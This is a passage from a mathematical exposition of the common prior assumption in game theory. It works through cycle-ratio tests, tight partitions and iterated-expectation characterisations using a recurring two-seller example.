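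Samet proves that p is a common prior exactly when it is invariant under the product of all the agents' matrices, whatever order they are multiplied in. Here the only invariant distribution of the other product, M_B M_A, is (46/105, 23/105, 9/105, 27/105). This differs from q, so no distribution is invariant under both products.

### Several components

Step 1 relies on another result of Samet's. A component has at most one common prior, because the agents' types fix the ratio between the probabilities of any two of its states. The common priors of the whole space are then exactly the mixtures of the common priors of its components.

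This holds because every cell of every agent lies inside a single component. If we mix the common priors of several components and condition the result on a cell, the other components have probability zero, which leaves the agent's type. Conversely, if a common prior of the whole space gives a component positive probability, conditioning on that component doesn't change the proportions within any of its cells, so the result is a common prior for the component.

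Now add a fifth state to the example, in which the market has closed. Both sellers know this when it happens, and both know that it hasn't happened in states 1 to 4, where their beliefs are the same as before. There are two components, {1,2,3,4} and {5}. In the consistent version, the common priors are

p = λ · (0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0) + (1 − λ) · (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), for any λ from 0 to 1.

In the inconsistent version, the first component has no common prior, but (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) is still a common prior for the whole space. Both sellers are certain of state 5 when it occurs, as this prior requires. Their other cells have prior probability zero, so their beliefs there don't matter.

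It is easy to misread this result. Suppose that the true state is 1, and someone enters all five states into a computer to find out whether Anna and Ben's beliefs could have come from a common prior. The computer finds a solution. Yet it is common knowledge between the sellers that the market is open, and their beliefs about each other's costs are the same ones that we have just shown to have no common prior. (Accordingly, they can still find a bet in states 1 to 4 that each expects to win, though no such bet exists in state 5.)

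The same trick works on any finite type space. If a modeller adds a state that everyone recognises, the enlarged space has a common prior whatever the agents believe elsewhere. A positive answer for a space with several components therefore shows only that at least one component has a common prior. A negative answer is more informative because it rules out a common prior on every component.

This follows from the usual definition and is known in the literature. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* proves a version of the result for whole spaces and gives a similar example with four states. Two agents have the same cells, {1,2} and {3,4}. Their beliefs agree in the first cell, but in the second, one gives the two states equal probability while the other is certain of state 3. The only common prior puts all its weight on the first cell.

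One remedy is to consider only the component that contains the actual state. Bonanno and Nehring (1996) argue in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information* that when a type space merely describes the beliefs people actually hold, one should define consistency relative to the true state. Their local common prior must give positive probability to the set of states reachable from the true state by moving repeatedly to a state that some agent considers possible. At state 1 of the five-state example, this set is {1,2,3,4}. The prior concentrated on state 5 gives this set probability zero, so it isn't a local common prior at state 1.

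The other remedy is to require full support, which suits a modeller who needs the whole space to be consistent, for example because she doesn't yet know which state will occur. This test is stricter, since the space fails it if any one component lacks a common prior.

Full support means that no weight in step 4 is zero. Hellman and Pintér express this geometrically as the condition that the agents' sets of priors meet at a point that isn't on the edge of any of them. In the consistent four-state example, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 for Anna and 0.5 and 0.5 for Ben, so the line segments that represent their priors cross between their endpoints. In the inconsistent five-state example, each seller's priors form a triangle with one corner for each of the seller's three types. The two triangles touch only at the corner for state 5, so there is no common prior with full support.

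### Agents who rule out the actual state

So far we have assumed that at every state, each agent gives that state positive probability. A common prior that gives positive probability to one state of a component then gives it to all of them, because every other state in the same cell must also have positive probability, and we can reach the whole component by moving from cell to cell. For a common prior, giving positive probability to every component, to every type and to every state are therefore equivalent conditions.

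Modellers sometimes let agents be certain of things that are false, though, as real people can be. The equations pM_i = p still identify the common priors, provided that each agent is certain of her own type. If some agent gives a state probability zero when it occurs, every common prior must also give it probability zero. If another agent gives that state positive probability when it occurs, every common prior must give probability zero to her whole cell, because otherwise the state's prior probability would be positive. Hellman (2013), in *Countable spaces and common priors*, calls a state singular if, when it occurs, some agents give it positive probability and others give it zero.

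One singular state can rule out every possible prior, as another example in *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* shows. The first agent has the cells {1,2} and {3,4} and divides her probability equally in each. The second has the cells {1,4} and {2,3}, and he divides his probability equally in {1,4} but is certain of state 2 in {2,3}. State 3 must therefore have prior probability zero. The first agent gives states 3 and 4 equal probability in {3,4}, so state 4 must also have prior probability zero. The same reasoning applies to state 1, because of the second agent's beliefs in {1,4}, and then to state 2, because of the first agent's beliefs in {1,2}. All four states would have probability zero, so no common prior exists.

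Without the assumption, a component can also have more than one common prior. Di Tillio (2001), in *Iterated Expectations with Common Beliefs*, gives an example with three states. One agent has the cells {1,2} and {3}, and is certain of state 1 in {1,2}. The other has the cells {1} and {2,3}, and is certain of state 3 in {2,3}. The cells connect all three states into one component, but only through state 2, which neither agent ever considers possible. Every mixture of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) is therefore a common prior.

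Di Tillio restores the earlier results by replacing components with smaller sets. These are the smallest non-empty events that every agent is certain of whenever they occur. In the example, they are {1} and {3}. Each set has at most one common prior, which gives all of its states positive probability. The common priors of the whole space are again the mixtures of these priors, and states outside these sets have prior probability zero.

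Full support no longer guarantees that the prior gives the actual state positive probability. The distribution (1/2, 0, 1/2) has full support because it gives every type of both agents positive probability. But if the true state is 2, one agent is certain of state 1 and the other of state 3, and their common prior gives this situation probability zero.

Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, requires the prior to give every information cell positive probability. If a cell has prior probability zero, the prior is consistent with the agent's beliefs in that cell but doesn't generate them. Lipman treats positive probability for the true world as a separate requirement and doesn't impose it, on the grounds that it concerns how beliefs relate to the world, not how the agents' beliefs relate to one another.

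The distinction is reasonable, but it makes a positive result weaker than it may sound. In Bonanno and Nehring's example, a game theorist knows that his name is spelled Harsanyi, and another person is certain that it is Harsaniy and that they both commonly believe so. The second person considers only the misspelled state possible, so that state is reachable from the true one. A prior that gives the misspelled state probability one is a local common prior at the true state, even though the two people flatly disagree there about the spelling. Lipman's requirement would exclude this prior, because it gives the game theorist's actual type probability zero. It would not exclude (1/2, 0, 1/2) in Di Tillio's example, where the agents also flatly disagree at state 2. To exclude both priors, one must also require the prior to give the actual state positive probability.

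## Testing by probability ratios around cycles

When every type gives positive probability to every state in its cell, we can test for a common prior without solving for one, by comparing probabilities two states at a time. Suppose that an agent's cell contains the states ω and ω′, and let t be her type there. Any common prior p must satisfy p(ω) = p(cell) · t(ω) and p(ω′) = p(cell) · t(ω′). Dividing the first equation by the second removes the unknown probability of the cell:

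p(ω) / p(ω′) = t(ω) / t(ω′).

(For now, assume that the space has a single component. A common prior then gives every state positive probability, so the division is allowed.)

Anna's low-cost type considers state 1 twice as likely as state 2, so any common prior must give them the same ratio. Where cells overlap, these ratios can be multiplied to compare states that no agent compares directly. In the consistent version, Ben's high-cost type considers state 2 two-thirds as likely as state 4. Under a common prior, state 1 must therefore be 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 times as likely as state 4, even though both sellers can always tell these two states apart.

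A chain is a sequence of states in which every step stays inside some agent's cell. The ratio of a step is the probability that this agent's type assigns to the state we leave, divided by the probability it assigns to the state we reach. The ratio of the chain is the product of the ratios of its steps. Under a common prior p, the probabilities of the states in between cancel, so every chain from ω to ω′ must have the ratio p(ω)/p(ω′). A cycle is a chain that returns to its starting state, so under a common prior its ratio must be one.

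In the four-state example, the cycle 1–2–4–3–1 uses each of the sellers' four types once:

| Step | Cell | Ratio, consistent version | Ratio, inconsistent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | Anna's {1,2} | 2 | 2 |
| 2 to 4 | Ben's {2,4} | 2/3 | 1 |
| 4 to 3 | Anna's {3,4} | 3 | 3 |
| 3 to 1 | Ben's {1,3} | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Product | | 1 | 1.5 |

The inconsistent version fails the test because its beliefs would require state 1 to be 1.5 times as likely as itself. Going around the cycle in the opposite direction would give 1/1.5 = 2/3, which also differs from 1, so the direction doesn't matter.

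We can't tell from the product whose belief is wrong. Changing Ben's high-cost type to (2/5, 3/5) restores consistency. We could instead keep Ben's beliefs and change Anna's high-cost type to give 1/3 to state 3 and 2/3 to state 4, which lowers her ratio from 3 to 2 and makes the product one.

### Building the prior from the ratios

So far we have shown only that a common prior makes every cycle's ratio equal to one. The converse also holds. Hellman and Samet prove it by constructing the prior, roughly as follows.

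We choose a starting state and give it weight 1. Any other state gets weight 1 divided by the ratio of a chain from the starting state to it. If every cycle has ratio one, the choice of chain doesn't matter. Going out along one chain and back along another makes a cycle, and reversing a chain inverts its ratio, so the two chains have the same ratio.

If two states are in the same cell of some agent, adding one step inside that cell turns a chain to the first into a chain to the second. The weights of the two states are therefore in the same proportion as the probabilities that the agent's type assigns to them. Since this is true of every cell of every agent, dividing the weights by their total in a finite space gives a common prior.

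If state 1 has weight 1 in the consistent version, state 2 gets weight 1/2, state 4 gets 3/4 and state 3 gets 1/4. The total is 5/2, and dividing by it gives (0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3), the prior we found by solving directly. In the inconsistent version the construction fails because state 4 gets weight 1/2 if we go through state 2 and 3/4 if we go through state 3.

The assumption of positive types is necessary. We can see this by adding a state 5, in which the market has closed, and a regulator who can't tell state 5 from state 1 but can identify states 2, 3 and 4. In both 1 and 5 he is certain that the market has closed. His cell {1,5} joins all five states into one component, and in the inconsistent version the sellers' cycle still has the ratio 1.5. Yet (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) is a common prior for all three. It gives the sellers' cycle probability zero, so the conflict there doesn't rule out this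 prior.

### Harsanyi's uniqueness theorem

The method goes back to Harsanyi's Theorem III, the main result of *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III*. By this theorem, the basic probability distribution of a consistent game is essentially unique.

In Harsanyi's model, a point is a combination of types, one for each player. If two points include the same type of some player, they lie in the same cell of her partition, and her beliefs fix the ratio of their probabilities. Harsanyi's proof chains these ratios from point to point. It sorts the points of positive probability into classes of points that Harsanyi calls "similar to one another". Within each class, every admissible distribution must have the same ratios.

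Hellman and Samet extend the argument from Harsanyi's combinations of types to any partitions with finitely or countably many states. Suppose the types are positive and p and p′ are both common priors on one component. Any two states ω and ω′ are joined by a chain, whose ratio equals both p(ω)/p(ω′) and p′(ω)/p′(ω′). So p and p′ have the same ratios, and since each sums to one, they are equal.

Harsanyi needs the word "essentially" because a game may split into component games. The players' beliefs don't determine how likely one component is relative to another, as with the two components of the five-state example.

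Theorem III assumes that the game is consistent and shows that the common prior is unique, so it does not show that a common prior always exists. Both versions of the sellers' example are compatible with the theorem, since neither has more than one common prior.

### Cycles in general partitions

In *From posteriors to priors via cycles*, Rodrigues-Neto (2009) used the ratios to test whether a common prior exists for any partitions of a finite space. His method starts with a diagram of the cells in the agents' partitions, which also shows the partitions' meet and join. The join is the partition the agents would have if they pooled their information. Each cycle in the diagram has a cycle equation, which requires the cycle's ratio to equal one. The posteriors are consistent with a common prior exactly when all these equations hold.

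Some cycles are shorter than the sellers'. If neither of two agents can tell ω from ω′, there is a two-step cycle that goes from ω to ω′ through one agent's cell and back through the other's. Its equation requires both agents to give the two states the same odds. The three-person example in *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* has a three-step cycle, from a to b to c and back to a. The product of its ratios is 1 × 1 × 1/3 = 1/3 rather than 1, so the example fails the test.

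Rodrigues-Neto also proves that one kind of belief always passes. Suppose that there are two players, that their pooled information would always identify the state, and that each player's beliefs about the other's cells do not depend on her own private information. Then a common prior exists. For the sellers, this would mean that Anna gives Ben's low costs the same probability x whatever her own costs are, and that Ben likewise always gives her low costs the probability y. The cycle 1–2–4–3–1 then has the ratio

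x/(1 − x) · y/(1 − y) · (1 − x)/x · (1 − y)/y = 1.

Under the common prior, their costs are independent, and both are low with probability xy. But a common prior doesn't require independence, since the costs are correlated under the common prior of the consistent version.

### How many cycles to check

The sellers' example has four states and only one cycle that matters, but larger spaces can have a huge number of cycles. If each seller had ten possible cost levels, there would be 100 states, and a cycle could pass through up to twenty of them without entering any cell twice.

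One can usually ignore long cycles. Hellwig (2011) shows in *From Posteriors to Priors via Cycles* that if every cell of each player's partition overlaps with every cell of every other player's, it is enough to check cycles of up to four steps. Harsanyi's type spaces always meet this condition because they contain every combination of types.

To see why this works for two sellers, we can arrange the states in a grid, with Anna's cells as rows and Ben's as columns. Suppose a six-step cycle runs through three rows and three columns. Because every row meets every column, we can cut across the cycle at a state where one of its rows meets one of its columns, which leaves two four-step rectangles. If we go round both rectangles in the right direction, the steps along the cut cancel, so the long cycle's ratio is the product of the rectangles' ratios. If both rectangles have a ratio of one, so does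 the long cycle.

Even the short cycles are partly redundant. A grid of ten rows and ten columns contains 45 × 45 = 2,025 rectangles, but checking the 81 that share one particular state as a corner is enough. Rodrigues-Neto (2011) found a general formula for the number of equations needed in *The Cycles Approach*, and it can be derived by drawing a few lines between the states.

In a cell with k states, draw k − 1 lines that connect all of them without forming a loop. More lines inside the cell would add nothing, since ratios taken from a single type can't contradict each other. With N agents, S states and C cells in total, this makes NS − C lines. If the space has a single component, S − 1 lines are enough to connect all its states, and each line beyond that closes one more loop. The number of equations to check is therefore

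NS − C − (S − 1) = (N − 1)S + 1 − C.

For the sellers this is 4 + 1 − 4 = 1, so the one product in the table is enough to determine whether they have a common prior. The cycle equation is also the one restriction that explains why, in the earlier count, the types had four free numbers and the prior had only three.

Rodrigues-Neto, Ryan and Taylor (2025), in *Cycle conditions for "Luce rationality"*, add a simple procedure for choosing the equations. One finds any loop in the figure, lists it, erases one of its lines, and repeats until no loops remain. Checking the equations for the listed loops is enough because taking logarithms turns the products into sums, which makes the equation for every other loop a combination of these.

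They developed this procedure for a different problem with the same mathematics. In a model of choice that Luce proposed in 1959, every option has a fixed positive value, and the probability that a person picks it from a menu is its value divided by the total value of the menu. If we replace menus with cells, options with states and values with prior probabilities, this is the formula for conditioning a common prior. Researchers on choice had also found the cycle condition, but not the results on redundancy. For example, if there are six options and every pair forms a menu, the usual test, called the product rule, checks all 20 cycles of three options. Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues show that it is enough to check the ten that include some fixed option.

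### Tight partitions

If the formula gives zero, there is nothing to check, so every set of positive types has a common prior. Hellman and Samet describe this case in terms of what the agents know. Knowledge is tight at a state if giving any agent more knowledge there always increases what is common knowledge. The agents' partitions are tight if it is common knowledge at some state that knowledge is tight.

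The second part of the definition matters because knowledge can be tight at some states and not at others. In one of Hellman and Samet's examples, the first agent has the cells {1,2} and {3,4}, and the second has {1,2,3} and {4}. Knowledge is tight at state 4 because the only way to give anyone more knowledge there is to split {3,4}, which makes state 4 a component of its own and so increases common knowledge. Knowledge isn't tight at state 3, because the second agent could learn there that the state isn't 1, and the components would stay the same. Since all four states belong to one component, it is never common knowledge that knowledge is tight.

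In a space with a single component, the partitions are tight if splitting any cell of any agent disconnects the component. In the figure with lines, this means there are no loops. If there were a loop, we could split a cell along one of its lines, and the rest of the loop would still connect the states. In a finite space, the partitions are therefore tight exactly when the agents have the maximum number of cells, (N − 1)S + 1, because the formula for the number of equations then gives zero.

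The sellers' partitions have four cells and would need five to be tight. If we split Ben's cell {2,4} in two, we can still get from state 2 to state 4 through states 1 and 3, so common knowledge doesn't increase.

If we delete state 4, at least one seller has low costs in every state. Anna's cells become {1,2} and {3}, and Ben's become {1,3} and {2}. The sellers still have four cells in total, which is the maximum for three states, so the partitions are tight. The states form a single chain, 2–1–3, without a cycle. If the sellers keep their beliefs in the cells {1,2} and {1,3}, state 1 is twice as likely as state 2 and four times as likely as state 3, which gives the common prior (4/7, 2/7, 1/7). We could find a common prior in the same way for any other beliefs in those cells. The two versions of the example also become identical, because they differed only in how Ben divided his probability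 between states 2 and 4.

### How rare common priors are

Hellman and Samet's theorem for finite spaces holds the partitions fixed and varies the beliefs. If the partitions are tight, the theorem guarantees a common prior. Otherwise, the consistent sets of posteriors, those with a common prior, are nowhere dense, and so negligible in the topological sense. This means that every set of posteriors has others arbitrarily close to it that are inconsistent and stay inconsistent under any sufficiently small change.

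For tight partitions and positive types, the theorem follows from the absence of cycles. We can approximate types with zeros as closely as we like by positive types. Each such approximation has a common prior, and some sequence of these priors converges to a common prior for the original types.

The example also illustrates the other half of the proof. If Ben learns Anna's costs, his cell {2,4} is split again and the partitions are tight. The remaining types then have exactly one common prior, (0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3). Any common prior for the original space must also be a common prior for the split one, so this is the only candidate. It gives states 2 and 4 odds of 2 to 3. The original space therefore has a common prior if and only if Ben holds exactly these odds in {2,4}.

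The same construction shows that learning can remove an inconsistency. In the inconsistent version, the sellers' beliefs have no common prior until Ben learns Anna's costs. They then have one, because he no longer holds the belief that conflicted with the rest. Hellman (2012), in *Common Priors and Uncommon Priors*, bounds the number of such refinements a space needs before it has a common prior, however far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start. Each split that leaves the component connected removes one cycle equation, so the sellers need at most one split.

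With more than one component, the partitions are tight if those of at least one component are. Adding a state that everyone recognises therefore always makes the space tight, because that state is a component by itself and has one cell for each agent, the maximum for one state.

Harsanyi type spaces are never tight, apart from trivial ones with a single state or a single player. They contain every combination of types, so the number of states grows much faster than the number of cells. With two sellers and ten cost levels each, there are 20 cells, but tightness would require 101. With three sellers and two levels each, there are 6 cells instead of the required 17, which leaves 11 independent equations that the sellers' beliefs must satisfy exactly. Hellman and Samet also mention Nyarko's earlier result that the consistent posteriors in a finite Harsanyi type space have measure zero, so a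 random draw from a continuous distribution over all possible posteriors would almost surely be inconsistent.

We can't infer from these theorems how often real people have a common prior, because people don't draw their beliefs at random. If Anna and Ben formed their beliefs by conditioning a shared prior on their costs, those beliefs satisfy the cycle equation automatically. The theorems' conclusion also depends on keeping the partitions fixed, because the hierarchies that come from a common prior are dense in the space of all belief hierarchies. The theorems still limit what anyone can learn by asking the two sellers for their probabilities. Rounded answers can show that the product around the cycle is not one if it is as far off as 1.5, but they can never show that it is exactly one.

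## Testing by iterated expectations

Agents with a common prior also agree, in the long run, about what they expect one another to expect. Samet introduces this test in *Iterated Expectations and Common Priors* with a story about two economists, Eve and Adam. We ask Eve what return she expects on IBM stock. Then we ask Adam what he expects her answer to have been. He doesn't know what information she has, but he can average her possible answers using his own probabilities. Next we ask Eve what she expects Adam's answer to have been, and we keep going back and forth. We also run a second sequence of questions that starts with Adam.

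Neither of them hears the other's answers, so their beliefs stay the same throughout. Each question only goes one level deeper into what they already believe about each other.

Samet proves that each sequence of answers converges to a number. Eve and Adam have a common prior exactly when, for every stock, the two sequences converge to the same number. That number is the stock's expected return under the common prior.

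### The theorem

Instead of the return on a stock, we can take any rule f that assigns a number to each state. Write E_i f for agent i's expectation of f, which may differ from state to state. We choose an infinite order in which to ask the agents, i₁, i₂, i₃ and so on, in which every agent recurs infinitely often. The iterated expectation of f for this order is the sequence

E_i₁ f, E_i₂ E_i₁ f, E_i₃ E_i₂ E_i₁ f, …

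Suppose that the space is finite and has a single component, and that every agent always gives the actual state positive probability. The theorem then has three parts:

- Every iterated expectation converges to a constant. The limit is the same number at every state, so its value is common knowledge.
- A common prior exists if and only if, for every f, this number is the same for all orders of the agents.
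- If p is the common prior, the number is pf, the expectation of f under p.

In a space with several components, the limit is constant on each component but may differ between them, so we apply the test to one component at a time.

Aumann's agreement theorem, the main result of *Agreeing to Disagree*, follows immediately. It concerns two people with a common prior whose probabilities for some event, α and β, are common knowledge. If we start with the first person, she answers α at every state, so every later answer is also α. If we start with the second person, every answer is β. With a common prior the two limits are equal, so α = β.

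### The two sellers' answers

Let f be 1 at state 1, where both sellers have low costs, and 0 at the other states. A seller's expectation of f is then the probability he or she assigns to state 1.

If we ask Anna first, she answers 2/3 when her costs are low and 0 when they are high. Ben doesn't know which answer she gave. When his own costs are low, he gives probability 4/5 to hers being low, so he expects her answer to be 4/5 · 2/3 = 8/15. When his costs are high, in the consistent version, he expects 2/5 · 2/3 = 4/15. Anna then takes the expectation of these two numbers, which is 4/9 if her costs are low and 1/3 if they are high.

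In each pair in the table below, the first number is the seller's answer when costs are low, and the second is the answer when costs are high.

| Answer | Anna first, consistent | Ben first, consistent | Anna first, inconsistent | Ben first, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667, 0 | 0.800, 0 | 0.667, 0 | 0.800, 0 |
| 2 | 0.533, 0.267 | 0.533, 0.200 | 0.533, 0.333 | 0.533, 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.444, 0.333 | 0.467, 0.333 | 0.467, 0.383 | 0.467, 0.367 |
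| 4 | 0.422, 0.378 | 0.422, 0.367 | 0.450, 0.425 | 0.433, 0.392 |
| 5 | 0.407, 0.389 | 0.411, 0.389 | 0.442, 0.431 | 0.425, 0.413 |
| Limit | 0.4 | 0.4 | 46/105 ≈ 0.438 | 44/105 ≈ 0.419 |

In the consistent version, both sequences tend to 0.4, the probability of state 1 under the common prior. In the inconsistent version, the limits differ, so there is no common prior.

Five answers are enough to show that the limits differ. Each answer is a weighted average of the two possible previous answers, so later answers can't leave the range between them. After five answers, the sequence that starts with Anna must stay between 0.431 and 0.442, and the one that starts with Ben between 0.412 and 0.425. To establish consistency, we need the exact limits, because two ranges that still overlap may separate later.

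### How the proof works

The proof uses each type matrix in two ways. If we write f as a column of numbers, the product M_i f lists agent i's expectation of f at every state. If we write a distribution p as a row, pM_i is the distribution after one jump of the Markov chain described earlier. Samet remarks that only the first use has a natural economic meaning, since people act on expectations and no random process is going on. But the order in which we carry out the multiplications doesn't matter:

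(pM_i)f = p(M_i f).

Suppose that p is a common prior. Then pM_i = p, so p(M_i f) = pf. That is, the average of agent i's expectations of f, weighted by p, equals the expectation of f under p. This average stays the same each time we ask another agent for their expectation of the previous agent's answer. In the consistent version, Anna's first answers average 0.6 · 2/3 + 0.4 · 0 = 0.4, and Ben's replies average 0.5 · 8/15 + 0.5 · 4/15 = 0.4. If the answers converge to a constant, that constant must be pf, whatever order we ask the agents in.

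We still have to show that they converge. Asking Anna and then Ben means multiplying f by M_B M_A, since the matrix next to f acts first. This product also describes a Markov chain that jumps first by Ben's matrix and then by Anna's. Both sellers always give the actual state positive probability, so the chain can stay where it is at either jump. In one round it can reach any state that shares a cell of either seller with the current state, by moving on that seller's jump and staying put on the other's. Over several rounds it can reach every state in the component, but it can never leave it.

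A finite chain of this kind has exactly one invariant measure, and every row of its matrix converges to that measure as we raise the matrix to higher powers. So if we ask Anna first, the answers converge to rf, where r is the invariant measure of M_B M_A. Asking the same person twice in a row changes nothing, because she knows her own expectation, so with two agents we only need to consider two sequences, one starting with Anna and one starting with Ben.

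With three or more agents, the order of questions might never settle into a repeating pattern. Samet handles such orders by tracking the gap between the highest and lowest possible answers, which averaging never widens. If, over some stretch of questions, every state contributes to the answer at every state with a weight of at least ε, the gap shrinks to at most 1 − 2ε times its previous size.

Samet shows that ε can't approach zero, even if we leave one agent out for longer and longer stretches. Let ε₀ be the smallest probability that any agent ever gives to the actual state, and let m be the number of states. The lower bound on the weights drops only when a question makes some state contribute to the answer at another state for the first time in that stretch. This can happen at most m² times, so the weights never fall below ε₀ raised to the power m². For the sellers this bound is (1/5)¹⁶,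 which is extremely cautious, since their gap actually shrinks to a sixth with every full round in the consistent version and to an eighth in the inconsistent one.

For the converse, suppose that the limits are the same for every order and every f. Then the products of the type matrices, in any order, all have the same invariant measure p. For the sellers, this means that

pM_A M_B = p.

Multiplying both sides on the right by M_A gives

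(pM_A) M_B M_A = pM_A.

So pM_A is an invariant measure of M_B M_A. The only invariant measure of that product is p. Therefore pM_A = p, and p is a prior for Anna. The same argument with the matrices exchanged shows that p is also a prior for Ben.

The same argument works for any number of agents. It uses only the rotations of a single order, so for three agents it is enough to compare the products for the orders 1–2–3, 2–3–1 and 3–1–2.

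### One product proves nothing

We have already found the invariant measures of the two products in the inconsistent version:

- M_B M_A (Anna asked first): r = (46, 23, 9, 27)/105
- M_A M_B (Ben asked first): q = (44, 25, 11, 25)/105

Within each of Anna's cells, r has the same proportions as her types, so r is a prior for Anna. It isn't one for Ben, because it gives states 2 and 4 odds of 23 to 27, whereas he considers them equally likely. In the same way, q is a prior for Ben but not for Anna.

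Every product has an invariant measure, so finding one doesn't prove that a common prior exists. But a common prior would have to be invariant for every product, so the invariant measure q of a single product is the only candidate. We can therefore compute q and multiply it by each agent's own matrix. If any of these multiplications changes q, the beliefs are inconsistent.

An invariant measure is an eigenvector of the matrix, so *Identifying Wisdom (of the Crowd)* (2021) restates the theorem as the condition that this eigenvector doesn't depend on the order of the agents. Hellman (2011), in *Iterated expectations, compact spaces, and common priors*, notes that standard numerical methods for Markov chains can then find the common prior, and extends the test to some infinite spaces.

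The test also has to cover enough different rules f. Both r and q give probability 69/105 to Anna having low costs and 55/105 to Ben having low costs. They differ only in how often both sellers have low costs at once. If we had asked the sellers about Ben's costs alone, both sequences would have tended to 55/105, and the inconsistent version would have passed. Samet points out that it is enough to test the rules that are 1 at a single state and 0 elsewhere, because every other f is a combination of these.

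### Answers that never settle

The theorem fails if agents may assign probability zero to the actual state. *Notes on Iterated Expectations* (Morris 2002) gives an example with the same cells as the sellers'. Suppose Anna is certain that Ben's costs are the same as hers, while Ben is certain that they are different. Let f be 1 if Anna's costs are low and 0 if they are high.

Anna's first answer is 1 if her costs are low and 0 if they are high. If Ben's costs are low, he is certain that Anna's are high, so he answers 0. If his costs are high, he answers 1. If Anna's costs are low, she is certain that Ben's are low too, so she now expects 0. If her costs are high, she expects 1. Her two answers have swapped, and they swap again in every later round. Morris shows that such cycles can't occur if the two agents' priors give positive probability to the same states and at least one agent has only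 finitely many types.

Anna and Ben have no common prior in this example, but the answers can also fail to converge when a common prior exists. The three-state example from Di Tillio has many common priors, but at state 2 one agent is certain of state 1 and the other of state 3. If f takes different values at states 1 and 3, the answers at state 2 alternate between these values forever.

Samet suggested that similar results would hold in general with common 1-belief in place of common knowledge. An event is common 1-belief when everyone gives it probability one, everyone gives probability one to everyone doing so, and so on.

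Di Tillio found that this is only partly right. In place of components, he uses the smallest non-empty events that every agent is certain of whenever they occur. If the space has just one such event, a common prior p exists exactly when, at the states in that event, it is common 1-belief that all iterated expectations of every f converge to pf. This restores the test for a common prior, but not the first part of Samet's theorem, that iterated expectations always converge, whether or not a common prior exists. In his example with three agents and four states, the only such event is the whole space, yet iterated expectations oscillate forever for some orders of the agents.

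### Recovering the prior from present beliefs

When Samet published his theorem, economists could already test for a common prior using the agents' present beliefs. The test is to check whether the agents could have common knowledge of a disagreement about the expected value of something, which amounts to looking for a bet. Samet observes that this determines whether a common prior exists but gives no clue about the probabilities it assigns to the states.

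The limits of iterated expectations contain this information. If we repeat the questions for each of the four states in the consistent version, the limits are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, which are the states' probabilities under the common prior.

We had already found these numbers by solving equations and by multiplying ratios, and Samet's theorem gives us a way to interpret them. The prior probability of an event is the number that the agents' present expectations approach as we iterate them, and it is common knowledge among the agents now. We don't have to assume that there was an earlier time when somebody held this prior. We couldn't seriously ask a real seller the tenth question, but each answer has a definite value that we can calculate from the type matrices.

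The interpretation doesn't depend on the agents maximising expected utility either. *(Un-)Common Preferences, Ambiguity, and Coordination* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Corrao and Lanzani, 2023) extends the result to agents with more general preferences. Such agents evaluate prospects in the same way in advance exactly when all the limits of their higher-order expectations are the same.

### Expectations of outside facts

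Golub and Morris (2017), in *Higher-Order Expectations*, see an apparent paradox in Samet's theorem. An agent's expectation of a quantity is a single number that many different beliefs can produce, yet expectations of expectations can determine whether the agents' full beliefs have a common prior.

Golub and Morris explain that Samet allows f to be any function of the state. Since a state includes everything the agents believe, f can depend on their beliefs in any way, which makes the test much stricter than it looks. Golub and Morris instead allow only those f that depend on a fixed set of outside facts, such as the sellers' costs or the value of an asset.

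The limits are then independent of the order exactly when the agents' beliefs have a weaker property, expectation-consistency. Each agent must have a prior. These priors can be different distributions, but they must agree on the expectation of every permitted f, and of every expectation and higher-order expectation of it. If the only outside fact is whether Ben's costs are low, the inconsistent version has this property, because r and q agree about everything that depends on only one seller's costs. With three agents, the property also doesn't depend on some beliefs about correlation. The first agent might believe that the other two always have identical types, or that their types are independent given the outside facts. If both beliefs give the same probabilities for each of the other two taken separately, every sequence of expectations has the same result under either belief.

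Golub and Morris also describe the limits when they depend on the order. With two agents, they can depend only on whom we ask first, and each limit is an expectation under one of that agent's own priors. In the inconsistent version, 46/105 is the probability of state 1 under r, a prior for Anna, and 44/105 is its probability under q, a prior for Ben. With three or more agents, the rest of the order may matter too. It doesn't if the agents have priors that agree on everyone's expectations and higher-order expectations of f, even if they disagree about f itself.

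### Networks and average expectations

People often care about several others at once. A trader who is going to resell an asset might meet buyers from any of several groups, so she wants to know what they expect on average. Golub and Morris (2020), in *Expectations, Networks, and Conventions*, describe such situations by giving each agent i a weight γ_ij for each agent j, with the weights of each agent adding up to one. These weights form a network. The higher-order average expectations are

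x_i(1) = E_i f, and x_i(n + 1) = Σ γ_ij E_i x_j(n), where the sum runs over all agents j.

Under a condition that makes the network and the beliefs connect all the agents' types, these numbers approach a single value, the consensus expectation. (If they go on cycling, their long-run average approaches it.)

Golub and Morris find the consensus with a Markov chain that jumps between the agents' types instead of between states. The probability of a jump from a type of agent i to a type of agent j is γ_ij times the probability that the first type assigns to the second. The consensus is the average of the types' own expectations of f, weighted by the chain's invariant measure.

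Suppose that each seller puts all the weight on the other. In the inconsistent version, the invariant measure assigns 69/210 and 36/210 to Anna's low-cost and high-cost types, and 55/210 and 50/210 to Ben's. If f is again 1 at state 1 and 0 elsewhere, the four types' expectations of f are, in the same order, 2/3, 0, 4/5 and 0. The consensus is therefore 46/210 + 44/210 = 3/7, halfway between the two limits we found before. In the consistent version, the consensus is 0.4.

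This number can determine what people do. Suppose that each agent chooses an action a_i that is partly a guess at f and partly an attempt to match the others:

a_i = (1 − β) E_i f + β Σ γ_ij E_i a_j.

As β approaches 1, agents care almost only about matching one another's actions, and every agent's action approaches the consensus expectation, whatever the agent's type. In a market where traders keep reselling an asset to one another, the price also approaches the consensus expectation as trading becomes more frequent.

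With a common prior, the consensus is the prior expectation of f, so it does not depend on the network, which describes who cares about whom. Golub and Morris prove that the consensus is the same for every network exactly when the agents' beliefs are expectation-consistent.

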